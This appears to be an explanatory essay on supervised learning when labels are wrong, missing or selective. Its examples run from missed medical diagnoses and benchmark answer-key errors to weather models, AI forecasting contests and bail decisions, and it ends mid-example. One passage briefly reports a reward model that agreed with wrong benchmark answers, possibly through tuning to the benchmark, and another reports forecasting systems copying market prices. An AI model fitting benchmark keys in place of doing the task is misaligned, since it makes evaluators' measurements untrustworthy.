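# Limits of Supervised Learning When Outcomes Cannot Be Observed or Verified

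## What supervised learning needs from its labels

Supervised learning is the standard method for building a predictor from past cases. Someone gathers cases with recorded answers, called labels, and a computer searches for a rule that predicts each label from the other facts about the case. Spam filters, credit scores, and programs that look for tumors in X-rays are built this way, and so are parts of language models. The ground truth is what the label should record. Textbooks usually treat the two as identical, which does little harm in many tasks. Problems arise when they differ or when nobody has an answer to record.

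### From examples to a predictor

*Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review for particle physicists, starts with the example of telling electrons from protons by the pattern of energy each particle leaves in a detector's sensors. The pattern is the input, x, and the label, y, is 0 for an electron and 1 for a proton. Nobody can write down a formula for the patterns, but a simulator can generate any number of them with labels attached. A neural network, which is a function with many adjustable numbers, turns each x into a prediction f(x). A loss function scores the prediction against the label, for instance by the squared difference (y − f(x))². Training adjusts the network's numbers step by step to reduce the average loss over the examples.

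A low average loss on the training examples is little evidence of low loss on new ones, since a flexible enough function can memorize the training examples. The developer therefore keeps some examples out of training and computes the average loss on those afterwards, which is called a held-out test. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) expresses the loss on the whole population as the loss on the training sample plus the gap between the two. A held-out test estimates this gap, assuming that all the examples, past and future, are independent draws from one population.

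The detector is an easy case because the simulator produces each pattern from a known particle, which makes the labels correct by construction. The main remaining worry is whether real particles behave like simulated ones. Most labels come from less reliable sources, such as a hospital's billing codes or a tired annotator.

### What the model converges to

Take all the cases that share one input x, and suppose that a fraction p of them carry the label 1. If the model answers v for that input, its average squared loss is

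p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)v²

The slope of this expression in v is 2(v − p), so the loss is smallest at v = p. Log loss, which charges −log v when the label is 1 and −log(1 − v) when it is 0, reaches its minimum at the same point. Duarte and colleagues give the general result: with enough data and a flexible enough function, training under either loss approaches

f(x) = E[recorded label | x]

that is, the average label among cases with that input. For a yes-or-no label this average is a probability.

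A model that isn't flexible enough can get the probabilities badly wrong even with unlimited data. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with logistic regression, a simple and popular model. The true probability in the example rises in steps from 0 to one half to 1, and the smooth curve that logistic regression must use cannot follow it. The model is therefore poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities don't match how often events occur. Large modern networks are often better calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues favor the explanation that if some simple adjustment of the outputs could still lower the loss, training would probably have found it.

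Even with unlimited data, a flexible model, and perfect optimization, the derivation contains no term for the ground truth. The fraction p is the share of cases whose *label* is 1, so the formula gives the truth only if the labels are correct.

### A disease that the records miss

In a hypothetical example, a disease affects 10% of the people in each of two groups, A and B. Doctors record it in 80% of cases in group A and 50% of cases in group B, and they never record it in a healthy person. To keep the arithmetic simple, the only useful input is the person's group. The average label in each group is the share of people who are ill times the share of ill people whose disease doctors record.

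| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 100 | 100 |
| Ill and recorded | 80 | 50 |
| Risk the model converges to | 8% | 5% |
| Diagnoses in held-out records | 8% | 5% |
| Ill among those without a diagnosis | 20 of 920 (2.2%) | 50 of 950 (5.3%) |

The model predicts a higher risk for group A than for group B, although the true risk is 10% in both. Testing on held-out records does not reveal the error, because those records come from the same doctors. In them, too, 8% of group A and 5% of group B have a diagnosis, so the model appears perfectly calibrated. A model that correctly predicted 10% for everyone would score worse.

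Collecting more records makes the estimate more precise without correcting it. With 1,000 people from group B, the estimate of 5% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. With 100,000 people, the standard error falls to about 0.07, but the estimate is still 5 points from the truth. How much this matters depends on how the model is used. A clinic that wants to find undiagnosed patients should look in group B, where an undiagnosed person is more than twice as likely to be ill as in group A, but a clinic that followed the model would look in group A.

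Analyzing the same records more cleverly cannot reveal the true rate of a disease on its own. A recorded rate of 5% fits a disease that affects 10% of people and that doctors diagnose half the time, but it fits equally well with a disease that affects 5% and that they always diagnose. Choosing between these requires an assumption from outside the data, and any correction is only as reliable as its assumptions. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) shows that the ratio of two groups' true rates can be recovered if there are no false diagnoses, if diagnosis is random among the ill within each group, and if the same symptoms imply the same chance of illness in both. In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) instead use the stage of disease at diagnosis, because groups that tend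 to be diagnosed late have probably gone undiagnosed at the earlier stages.

Finding a real counterpart to groups A and B requires a measurement that does not depend on a doctor's decision to test. UK Biobank, a British research cohort, has one because it tested participants' blood at enrollment regardless of clinical need. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) compared those results with the medical records of 186,449 people. The disease was missing from the records of 19% of participants with blood values in the diabetes range, 32% of those in the chronic kidney disease range and 62% of those in the anemia range. The researchers then trained models on identical inputs but different labels and used each model to select a tenth of the undiagnosed participants for testing. Compared with models trained on the blood results, models trained on recorded diagnoses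 found 26% fewer people with values in the diabetes range, 23% fewer in the kidney disease range and 29% fewer in the anemia range.

Some doctors may have had good reason to leave a borderline value uncoded, since one abnormal reading is not a diagnosis. But this can't explain the whole shortfall, which grew to 48% when the researchers counted only hemoglobin well below the anemia threshold. Doctors also recorded anemia more often in the most deprived participants and in those who were not white, so a developer who made the natural assumption that these groups were recorded less often would have corrected the labels in the wrong direction.

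### Random error and systematic error

Label errors can be less damaging than this when they are random. An instrument with random error reads too high as often as it reads too low, and by as much, so the average of many readings approaches the true value. Systematic error, such as the missed diagnoses in group B, goes in the same direction in similar cases, so averaging does not remove it.

Neural networks can learn from labels that are mostly wrong if the errors are random. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) took a standard collection of handwritten digits and added 100 randomly labeled images for every correctly labeled one. Their best network still classified 91% of new digits correctly. Out of every 101 labels, about 11 are right (the clean one, plus ten that are right by chance), while each of the nine wrong digits appears about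 10 times. The correct label is therefore still slightly more common than any other, and with enough data that small difference is enough for the network to learn from.

The result holds only if the number of clean examples grows with the noise and the correct label remains the most frequent. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 clean examples with ten random labels for every clean one, and 10,000 with fifty. Accuracy stayed high when the errors were skewed toward particular wrong digits, and fell only as one wrong digit became about as common as the correct one.

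Even under these conditions, the labels preserve the best guess but not the probability. If a clerk flips one entry in ten at random, a disease with a true rate of 10% appears in 18% of the records, because 9 points come from ill patients recorded correctly and 9 from healthy patients recorded as ill. High-risk patients still rank above low-risk ones. The 18% greatly overstates the true risk, but anyone who knows the clerk's error rate can correct it.

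Real label errors are probably not often random, since people mislabel the confusing cases. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, notes that much of the theory assumes errors don't depend on the input, and that a statistical test on Clothing1M, a popular real-world dataset, rejected this assumption. In experiments with digits, *Trained Model in Supervised Deep Learning is a Conditional Risk Minimizer* (2022) found that networks tolerated uniform noise better than errors from misreading or from a consistent slip, which are the kinds manual annotation tends to produce.

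### Why a held-out test shares the faults of its labels

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) distinguish two models that developers tend to conflate. The prediction model maps inputs to labels. The measurement model is the assumption, often unstated, that connects the label to what people care about. Held-out data can test only the prediction model. To examine the measurement model, Guerdan and colleagues recommend, among other things, the Oracle Test, a thought experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues in which one imagines a machine that predicts the label without error and considers what problems would remain. In the disease example, nearly all of them would, because the oracle would identify exactly the people whom doctors go on to diagnose and would still miss half the patients in group B.

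Researchers can count label errors when they can examine the cases again. ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, has been a standard test for image recognition for years. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), estimated that at least 6% of the labels in its validation set are wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used a later and complete re-annotation and found that 11.1% are wrong. If Guo's figure is right, a flawless classifier would score at most about 89%, and any score above that would come from reproducing the annotators' mistakes.

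Label errors are also concentrated among the items that models get wrong, where they are most misleading. Guo collected the images that every one of 66 classifiers got wrong, which a benchmark builder might well keep as hard examples. About 61% of them were mislabeled. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported that, among the audited coding problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. *HLE-Verified* (2026) found that repairing the faulty items in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, raised the measured accuracy of eight leading models by 7 to 10 points on average.

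Errors in an answer key can raise a model's score as well as lower it. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) flagged questions on which stronger models agreed with the official answer less often than weaker ones, a sign that the key is wrong. On these questions, one reward model (a model that scores the answers of other models) agreed with the wrong key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have been trained on the benchmark's data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. The response data were not enough to tell which.

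### Ways the truth can be missing

All these audits depended on a check more reliable than the original label, such as a second look at the photograph or a careful reading of the test code. Often no such check exists, and the reasons vary.

- The truth arrives late. Nobody knows today whether a bank will fail next year, but in a year everyone will. Such a question is verifiable after the fact.
- An earlier decision hides it. A court can see whether a defendant would have returned for trial only if a judge let that defendant go, so the labels are selective.
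- A proxy replaces it. Illness is hard to measure and spending on care is easy, so the spending becomes the label.
- People dispute it. Two careful readers can disagree about whether a comment is toxic, with no further fact to settle the matter.
- The evaluator cannot judge it. An evaluator is whoever or whatever supplies the verdict on an output, and a long proof or a large program may be beyond that evaluator's ability.
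- The object does not exist yet. No one has measured the strength of an alloy that no one has made.

One case can have several of these problems at once, and a delay can hide a more serious one. For example, later diagnoses reveal only some of the cases missing from medical records. Checking a diagnostic model against the diagnoses of the following years works tolerably for diabetes, since doctors recognized 81% of the unrecorded cases within five years, but for anemia they recognized only 31%. When Jeong and colleagues compared anemia models trained on four kinds of label, the model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at detecting low hemoglobin at enrollment.

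### Predicting an answer and designing something new

In a prediction problem, a model is given a case and has to predict the answer. The cases come from the world, ideally from the same population as the training examples, and the developer does not pick them.

Labels recording who dropped out of school can train a model to predict dropout, but they don't show what would have kept those students enrolled. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji et al., 2025) discusses school warning systems that flag students at risk of dropping out. A study of Wisconsin's system suggested that it had little or no effect on student outcomes, whereas a data-driven advising program at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a randomized trial.

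Design departs further from the textbook setting because the engineer chooses the input x instead of being given it. An engineer who wants a stronger alloy looks for a composition whose predicted strength is as high as possible, and the search leads away from the alloys in the training data because the new alloy has to be stronger than they are. The assumption of a single population then fails. A held-out test measures the average error on alloys like the old ones, so it does not guarantee accuracy on a composition chosen because its predicted strength is high.

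Training a model to imitate past designs has a different problem, which follows from the formula for what a model converges to. Suppose that half of the engineers who had to get a road past a hill went left around it and half went right. Under squared loss, the best prediction is the average of their routes, which goes through the hill. A generative model avoids this by producing one plausible route instead of the average, but it still reproduces the range of what engineers have done before. An open-ended design problem has no stored correct answer and may have many good ones, so to learn whether a new route is better than the old ones, someone has to survey it, build it, or find a check reliable enough to replace building it.

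## Forecasting events whose outcomes arrive later

Weather forecasts are verifiable after the fact. The answer is missing when the forecaster needs it but arrives a few days later, and nobody has to build or survey anything to check the forecast. Weather services also have decades of records and receive new answers every day, so weather is close to the best case for supervised learning outside a simulator.

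### Weather models that learn from records

Weather services have relied on numerical weather prediction since the 1950s. A supercomputer divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the equations of physics to calculate how each cell will change from a starting state. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) obtains this starting state by combining readings from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a recent short-range forecast (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026).

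A learned weather model is trained on examples instead of solving physical equations. Each example pairs the state of the atmosphere at one moment, the input, with the state a few hours later, the label. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, predicts six hours ahead, uses that prediction as the new starting state, and repeats this until it has a ten-day forecast. Most learned models get their examples from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather in which a physics-based model fills the gaps between old observations. They therefore learn a good deal of physics indirectly, as *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) points out.

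Lee (2026) reports in *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나*, a Korean review of published comparisons, that GraphCast beat ECMWF's main physics-based model, HRES, on more than 90% of 1,380 measures. That result came from the developer's own study, but weather services have since reached similar conclusions. ECMWF put a learned model into operation in 2025 and found it up to 20% better than its physics-based model at predicting tropical cyclone tracks. In December 2025, the US weather agency NOAA introduced a model that produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3% of the computing power of its physics-based counterpart.

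The results for hurricanes are especially strong. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Lowry (2026) reports that by September, Google DeepMind's model had predicted the tracks of 2026 storms in both the Atlantic and the Pacific more accurately than any other public model and the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. The comparison uses verification data from a former branch chief at the center. According to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources WeatherNext AI Cyclone Forecasting Model* (2026), the model's three-day cyclone forecasts are as accurate as two-day forecasts used to be.

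A model trained with squared loss averages the possible outcomes, so when a storm could take either of two paths, it predicts a faint storm spread across both. DeepMind's GenCast instead generates many separate possible futures. According to Lee's summary, it beat ECMWF's ensemble, a set of physics-based runs from slightly different starting states, on 97.2% of 1,320 measures.

Even in weather forecasting, the labels are not quite the ground truth. Researchers usually score learned models against ERA5, the same reconstruction that supplied the training labels, so a model can reproduce ERA5's errors without being penalized. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026) raises this objection and uses weather stations as a separate check. Unlike the missed diagnoses, these errors are easy to look for, because thermometers are cheap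 and widespread. Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench* also helps by scoring forecasts live and ranking learned and physics-based models daily.

### Why scoring by outcomes rewards honesty

Many questions about the future have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a bank will fail this year. A forecaster answers with a probability, which is usually graded by the Brier score, the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

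This is the squared loss from model training, so its expected value is again lowest at the true chance. If that chance is 0.7 and the forecaster states q, the expected loss is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)²

If a forecaster believes an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, stating 0.7 gives an expected squared error of 0.21. Stating 0.9 raises it to 0.25, and stating 1 raises it to 0.30. Squared error is called strictly proper because forecasters minimize their expected loss only by stating the probability they believe. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome lacks this property. With the same belief, stating 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.42 and stating 1 gives 0.30, so the forecaster can lower their expected loss by exaggerating.

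A proper score rewards forecasters for stating what they believe, whether or not the belief is accurate. This incentive relies on forecasters caring about their average score. In a contest that pays only the winner, a forecaster may do better by exaggerating, which worsens their average score but raises their chance of an exceptionally good one.

### What a single outcome shows

Helzner (2026) writes in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* that "a good outcome is not the same as a good decision," because the outcome depends partly on luck. The same is true of forecasts. If the true chance of an event is 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.9 will beat one who says 0.7 on a single question 70% of the time. The forecaster who says 0.7 does better only on average, by 0.04 points per question on the Brier score. Because the difference in scores varies between questions, it takes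 about 84 independent questions for that advantage to reach twice its standard error. Distinguishing 0.7 from 0.75 in this way takes about 1,340 questions.

In October 2026 Hurricane Isaias came ashore in the Florida Panhandle. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that DeepMind's model had pointed there from the start, while conventional models at first pointed toward Louisiana. Lowry's averages over many storms are much better evidence than this single case.

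### Language models that forecast world events

A language model can try to answer questions for which no table of past measurements exists. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) gives the example, dated July 1, 2026, of whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. A rule fixed in advance specifies the source that determines the answer, here an Office for National Statistics release on August 13.

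Resolved questions can serve as training data. The developer gives the model a past question and news from before the question's date, and the model reasons its way to a probability. That probability is scored against the known outcome, and training makes reasoning that scored well more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that the scoring rule should be proper so that training does not reward the model for misstating its probabilities. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) provides past periods that can be replayed for such training and holds out 230 events for testing.

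AI forecasters are usually compared with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark of questions about future events, found that expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which no AI system had done before.

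Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a more direct contest in which teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same new questions. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals' probability. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20, so where the professionals gave the actual outcome 70%, the bots typically gave it about 57%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a latest score of −0.26, which corresponds to 69.8% against 70%. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

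Failing to find a difference does not show that none exists. In Metaculus's spring round, the bots scored −1.25 on 99 shared questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have had a modest lead. Early leads can also be luck, particularly when many systems compete. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) notes that four DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March, but three had dropped below them by April as more questions resolved.

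Good Judgment has a stake because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objections are serious. In *Not So Fast*, it points out that ForecastBench compares today's AI with human forecasts from July 2024, made by people who worked largely alone and rarely updated. The two groups have answered none of the same questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The near-tie at Metaculus, where the human forecasts are recent, suggests that the old baseline does not fully explain AI's results on ForecastBench.

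Good Judgment's other complaint, that systems copy the market price, is harder to dismiss. On ForecastBench's market questions, the systems see the current price, and one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested every entrant with enough resolved market questions. Of these, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none, including the superforecasters' median, clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. A system may therefore be able to match humans on these questions by doing little more than staying close to the market price.

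Good Judgment also cites as a success its forecast for the US Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting. Before the meeting, its superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and an AI system had dipped below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but a forecast of 100% gets a perfect score whenever the event happens, so this one case cannot show whether the forecasters had good judgment or were overconfident. The company also claims to have beaten the market consistently on such decisions, and a record of that kind could help show which it was.

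### Later information in tests on past questions

Waiting for answers is slow, so developers often test models on questions that have already resolved. Later information can then leak into the test. A model may have learned the outcome from its training data, and restricting its searches cannot remove that knowledge. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* therefore requires every question to be dated after the tested models were trained. Searches can also return later information, since websites revise old pages without changing the displayed date. The choice of questions can also reveal outcomes, because someone who writes questions about last year while looking at last year's news will tend to ask whether a minister will resign in cases where one did.

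Small leaks matter because the differences between good forecasters are small. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the superforecasters led the best models by 0.017 Brier points. A leak that revealed one answer in six to a model scoring about 0.10 would have closed that gap. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported results indistinguishable from superforecasters', based partly on old ForecastBench questions. Results on old questions need more caution than live results, though later live results make this one more believable.

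### Rare events and changed conditions

Average scores over many questions give little information about how well a forecaster predicts rare events. If the true chance of a disaster is 1%, a forecaster who says 0% has an expected Brier score only 0.0001 worse than one who says 1%, and detecting that difference by the same standard as before takes about 1,600 such questions. A logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty when an event happens that the forecaster had called impossible, but only once the event happens.

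Learned weather models have looked weakest on rare events. Lee describes a May 2026 paper in *Science Advances* in which HRES consistently beat GraphCast and two other learned models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. A likely reason is that a record lies outside anything in the training data for that place, while the equations of physics still hold there. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Weather Models in Reproducing Mesoscale Tornado-Favorable Convective Environments* (2026) compared learned models on ten outbreaks of tornado-favorable conditions and found that scores based on average error diverged from scores based on events. One event-based score, the critical success index, is the number of hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. It includes false alarms because otherwise a forecaster who warned of a tornado every day would get a perfect score.

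Conditions can also change so that past questions stop resembling new ones. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, by the end of the year, and AI did. Repeated misses in the same direction look like systematic error, although events with a 5% chance do happen and some experts deny that forecasts about AI have a special problem. The strength of the evidence is hard to judge because questions about AI progress share causes, so ten misses may amount to only one or two independent ones.

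### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts because people act on it. A prediction that a bank will fail can start a run that makes it fail, and a warning that a storm will kill many people can prompt an evacuation that saves them. The bank forecast then looks accurate, and the storm warning looks like a false alarm. A model trained on these records will learn the combined effect of the danger and people's response to the forecast.

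Officials often want to know what would happen under each of two policies, but they can observe only the outcome of the one they adopt. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. For example, the economy may do badly in the years after a party wins because a bad economy helped it win. The institute is now using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what effect it has, though only within the game.

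### Questions that resolve in decades

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that a panel of AI experts and superforecasters made in April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

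No one can score these dates yet. They apply only if most panelists eventually agree that AGI exists, so if that never happens, they can never be scored. The outcome also depends on the panel's judgment rather than a direct measurement, so each panelist has to predict colleagues' future opinions as well as the technology. Such questions are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report from the same project after readers noticed that it had misdescribed one.

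The experts in the same survey also forecast the longest software task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that an AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a model had reached 3.1 hours. Short-term questions like this can show which forecasters are badly wrong about the current pace of progress, but a forecaster who answers them correctly may still be wrong about 2050.

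### Scoring forecasts without an outcome

Consistency checks don't require outcomes. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.7 and gives 0.5 to its not happening, the two add up to 1.2, so at least one is wrong. Replacing them with 0.6 and 0.4 lowers the total squared error by 0.02 whether or not the event happens. Treating consistency as a sign of accuracy, however, assumes that careless forecasters contradict themselves more than careful ones do. Helzner points out that an agent can be fully consistent and still disagree with the answer key. Some methods for getting answers out of language models without labels face the same difficulty. Rewarding consistency can even discourage corrections, because if a hundred forecasts rest on the same false premise, correcting one of them makes the set less consistent.

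Another substitute scores each forecaster by the squared distance between their forecast and the median of the others' forecasts. This works if the group is about right on average and its members do not copy one another. A forecaster then does best by reporting the median they expect, which may be close to their honest view if they have ordinary information, but not if they know better than the group. If the true chance is 0.7 and the group's median is 0.3, the one person who reports 0.7 receives a penalty of 0.16, while someone who copies the median receives none.

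Peer prediction is designed to reward honest answers without rewarding agreement. Its best-known form is the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec of MIT published in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Respondents earn points for accurate predictions, and a bonus if their answer is more common than the group predicted. The bonus is the logarithm of a ratio, the answer's actual share divided by the geometric mean of its predicted shares.

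Suppose that 40% of a large panel expects AGI by 2050. Those who expect it predict that 40% of the panel will say so, and the rest predict 25%. The geometric mean of all the panel's predictions is about 30%, so "yes" scores ln(0.40/0.302), or about 0.28, and "no" scores about −0.13 by the same calculation. Panelists expect to score higher by answering honestly because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Those who hold a view expect it to be more common than the rest of the panel does, so they also expect its actual share to exceed the average prediction.

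Prelec proved that under the Bayesian truth serum, answering honestly is each respondent's best strategy if everyone else answers honestly. The proof assumes a large group of rational respondents who start from the same background beliefs, and that respondents who hold the same opinion draw the same conclusions about the others. Even under these assumptions, the method elicits what people believe, which may be false. If the members of a panel have all accepted the same mistaken argument, they earn bonuses by sincerely reporting its conclusion. Copies of one language model, or several models trained on much the same text, are likely to share such mistakes.

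A related method can sometimes find the truth when the majority is wrong. It asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then picks the answer that is more common than predicted. For example, many people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know that it is Harrisburg also tend to know that others will get it wrong, so "no" is more common than predicted. The method depends on an informed minority that knows both the answer and the common mistake. It is doubtful that anyone yet knows this much about the date of AGI.

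## Bail decisions when only released defendants can be observed

US judges decide millions of times a year whether to release a defendant before trial, usually soon after an arrest. They are supposed to base the decision largely on a prediction of whether the defendant would miss a court date or commit a crime if released. The court can learn whether that prediction was correct only if the judge releases the defendant, whereas a weather forecaster learns what happened whatever the forecast was.

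*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, calls such data selectively labeled because judges' decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. Lenders have the same problem, since they learn about repayment only from the people they lend to. Selective labeling is in one respect a worse problem than missed diagnosis, because a blood test can still find a disease that a doctor missed, but no later measurement can show whether a detained defendant would have missed court if released.

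### What released defendants show about the rest

Suppose 100 defendants have similar records. A judge releases 70 of them, and 14 of those (20%) miss court. If the judge had released all 100, the 14 would still have missed court, and the other 30 would have added anywhere from 0 to 30 more. The rate for the whole group would therefore have been between 14% and 44%.

In general, if a share r of defendants is released and a fraction m of those miss court, the rate for everyone lies between

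rm and rm + (1 − r)

The width of this range is 1 − r, the share of defendants detained. More cases from the same judge make the estimates of its two ends more precise but do not narrow the range.

Suppose 100 defendants have the same record, a judge releases 70 of them, and 14 of those miss court. A model trained on the released defendants will predict a 20% chance of missing court. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that such a model estimates the chance among released people with a given record, whereas the court wants to know the chance among everyone with that record. The two would be equal if the judge had chosen whom to detain at random, but judges see things in the courtroom that the data omit. Suppose the judge released exactly the 70 who came with a relative, and the other 30 would have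 missed court 60% of the time. Releasing everyone would then have led to 18 more missed dates, so the true rate is 32%.

Testing the model on held-out defendants would not reveal the error, because a judge also released every held-out defendant who has a label. If a court trusted the model and released all 100 defendants, it would expect 6 more missed court dates from the additional 30 but get 18.

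### Imputing and reweighting

The most direct way to narrow the range is imputation, which fills in the missing outcomes using released defendants with similar records. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a common version in which a model estimates each rejected person's probability of the outcome and draws a label at random with that probability. Accepted people keep their real labels. In the example, this adds 6 expected missed dates for the 30 detained defendants and gives a rate of 20% for the whole group.

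Imputation assumes that released and detained defendants with the same record are equally risky. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". It fails in the example because the judge considered the relatives, who did not appear in the record.

Reweighting keeps only the real labels but counts some of them more heavily. If judges release 90% of first-time defendants and 30% of those who have missed court before, each released person in the first group stands for about 1.1 people and each in the second for about 3.3. This restores the original mix of defendants but assumes that released and detained people with the same record are alike.

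Reweighting also requires every defendant to have some chance of release, which is often not the case. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder or for violating a domestic violence protective order may be ineligible for bail. If no one in a group is ever released, there are no labels to reweight, and a model's predictions for that group are extrapolated from other people.

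If judges would almost never release a certain kind of defendant, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using the judges' decision as the label. The developer records all such defendants as high-risk and applies reweighting to the rest. They tried the idea on data from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The data included the first report about each of 47,305 children. The outcome, whether the child was later placed outside the home, was available only for investigated reports.

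One experiment used altered labels, under which workers were always right to dismiss a report. A model trained only on investigated reports then did badly on the dismissed ones, and testing it on investigated reports did not reveal the problem. On the real labels the method changed little, probably because workers dismissed few reports with near certainty. The method also assumes that agreement among experts is a sign that they are right, so any prejudice they all share ends up in the training data.

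### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Judges differ in how many people they release, and in many courts the choice of judge depends on who is working that day. New York City courts assign judges almost at random among defendants who appear in the same courtroom, on the same shift and at the same time of year. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, checked this by testing whether defendants' recorded characteristics were related to their judge's leniency. Near-random assignment should also balance unrecorded characteristics across judges, which imputation and reweighting cannot do.

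Suppose a more lenient judge receives 100 defendants from the same pool, releases 90, and 24 of them miss court. If all 100 had been released, between 24% and 34% would have missed court. Apart from chance differences, the same range applies to the stricter judge's 100 defendants, since they came from the same pool. Between 10 and 20 of the 30 people the stricter judge detained would therefore have missed court, so the imputed rate of 20% for the whole group is too low.

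Applying such bounds requires groups of similar defendants, and these groups shrink quickly as defendants are matched on more characteristics. Even if Rambachan and Ludwig had reduced every recorded characteristic to a yes or no, their 569,265 cases would have fallen into 134,062 combinations, with about four cases in each on average. They instead grouped defendants by predicted risk and took their bounds from the most lenient fifth of judges.

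Extrapolation can narrow a range to a single number. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone, so that almost no outcomes are missing. Such a judge may not exist, but researchers can extend the trend across real judges to a release rate of 100%. In the example, the rate of missed dates among released defendants rises from 20% for the judge who releases 70% to about 27% for the judge who releases 90%. A straight line through these points reaches 30% when everyone is released.

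That is close to the 32% assumed above, but the trend may not be straight. The defendants whom even lenient judges detain could be far riskier than the rest. Extrapolation is safer when some judges release almost everyone. It is impossible when every decision-maker makes the same choice, as can happen when doctors decide to withdraw life support.

### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced contraction, a method for comparing an algorithm with a judge without estimating any missing outcomes. It works as follows for the two judges in the example.

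1. Take the 90 defendants whom the lenient judge released. All of their outcomes are known.
2. Rank them by the algorithm's predicted risk.
3. Detain the 20 with the highest predicted risk, on paper, which leaves 70 released.
4. Count how many of the remaining 70 missed court, and compare this with the 70 whom the stricter judge released.

Suppose that 12 of the 20 defendants whom the algorithm detained had in fact missed court.

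| Per 100 similar defendants | Released | Missed court | Rate among released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 24 | 27% |
| Stricter judge | 70 | 14 | 20% |
| Lenient judge, then algorithm | 70 | 12 | 17% |

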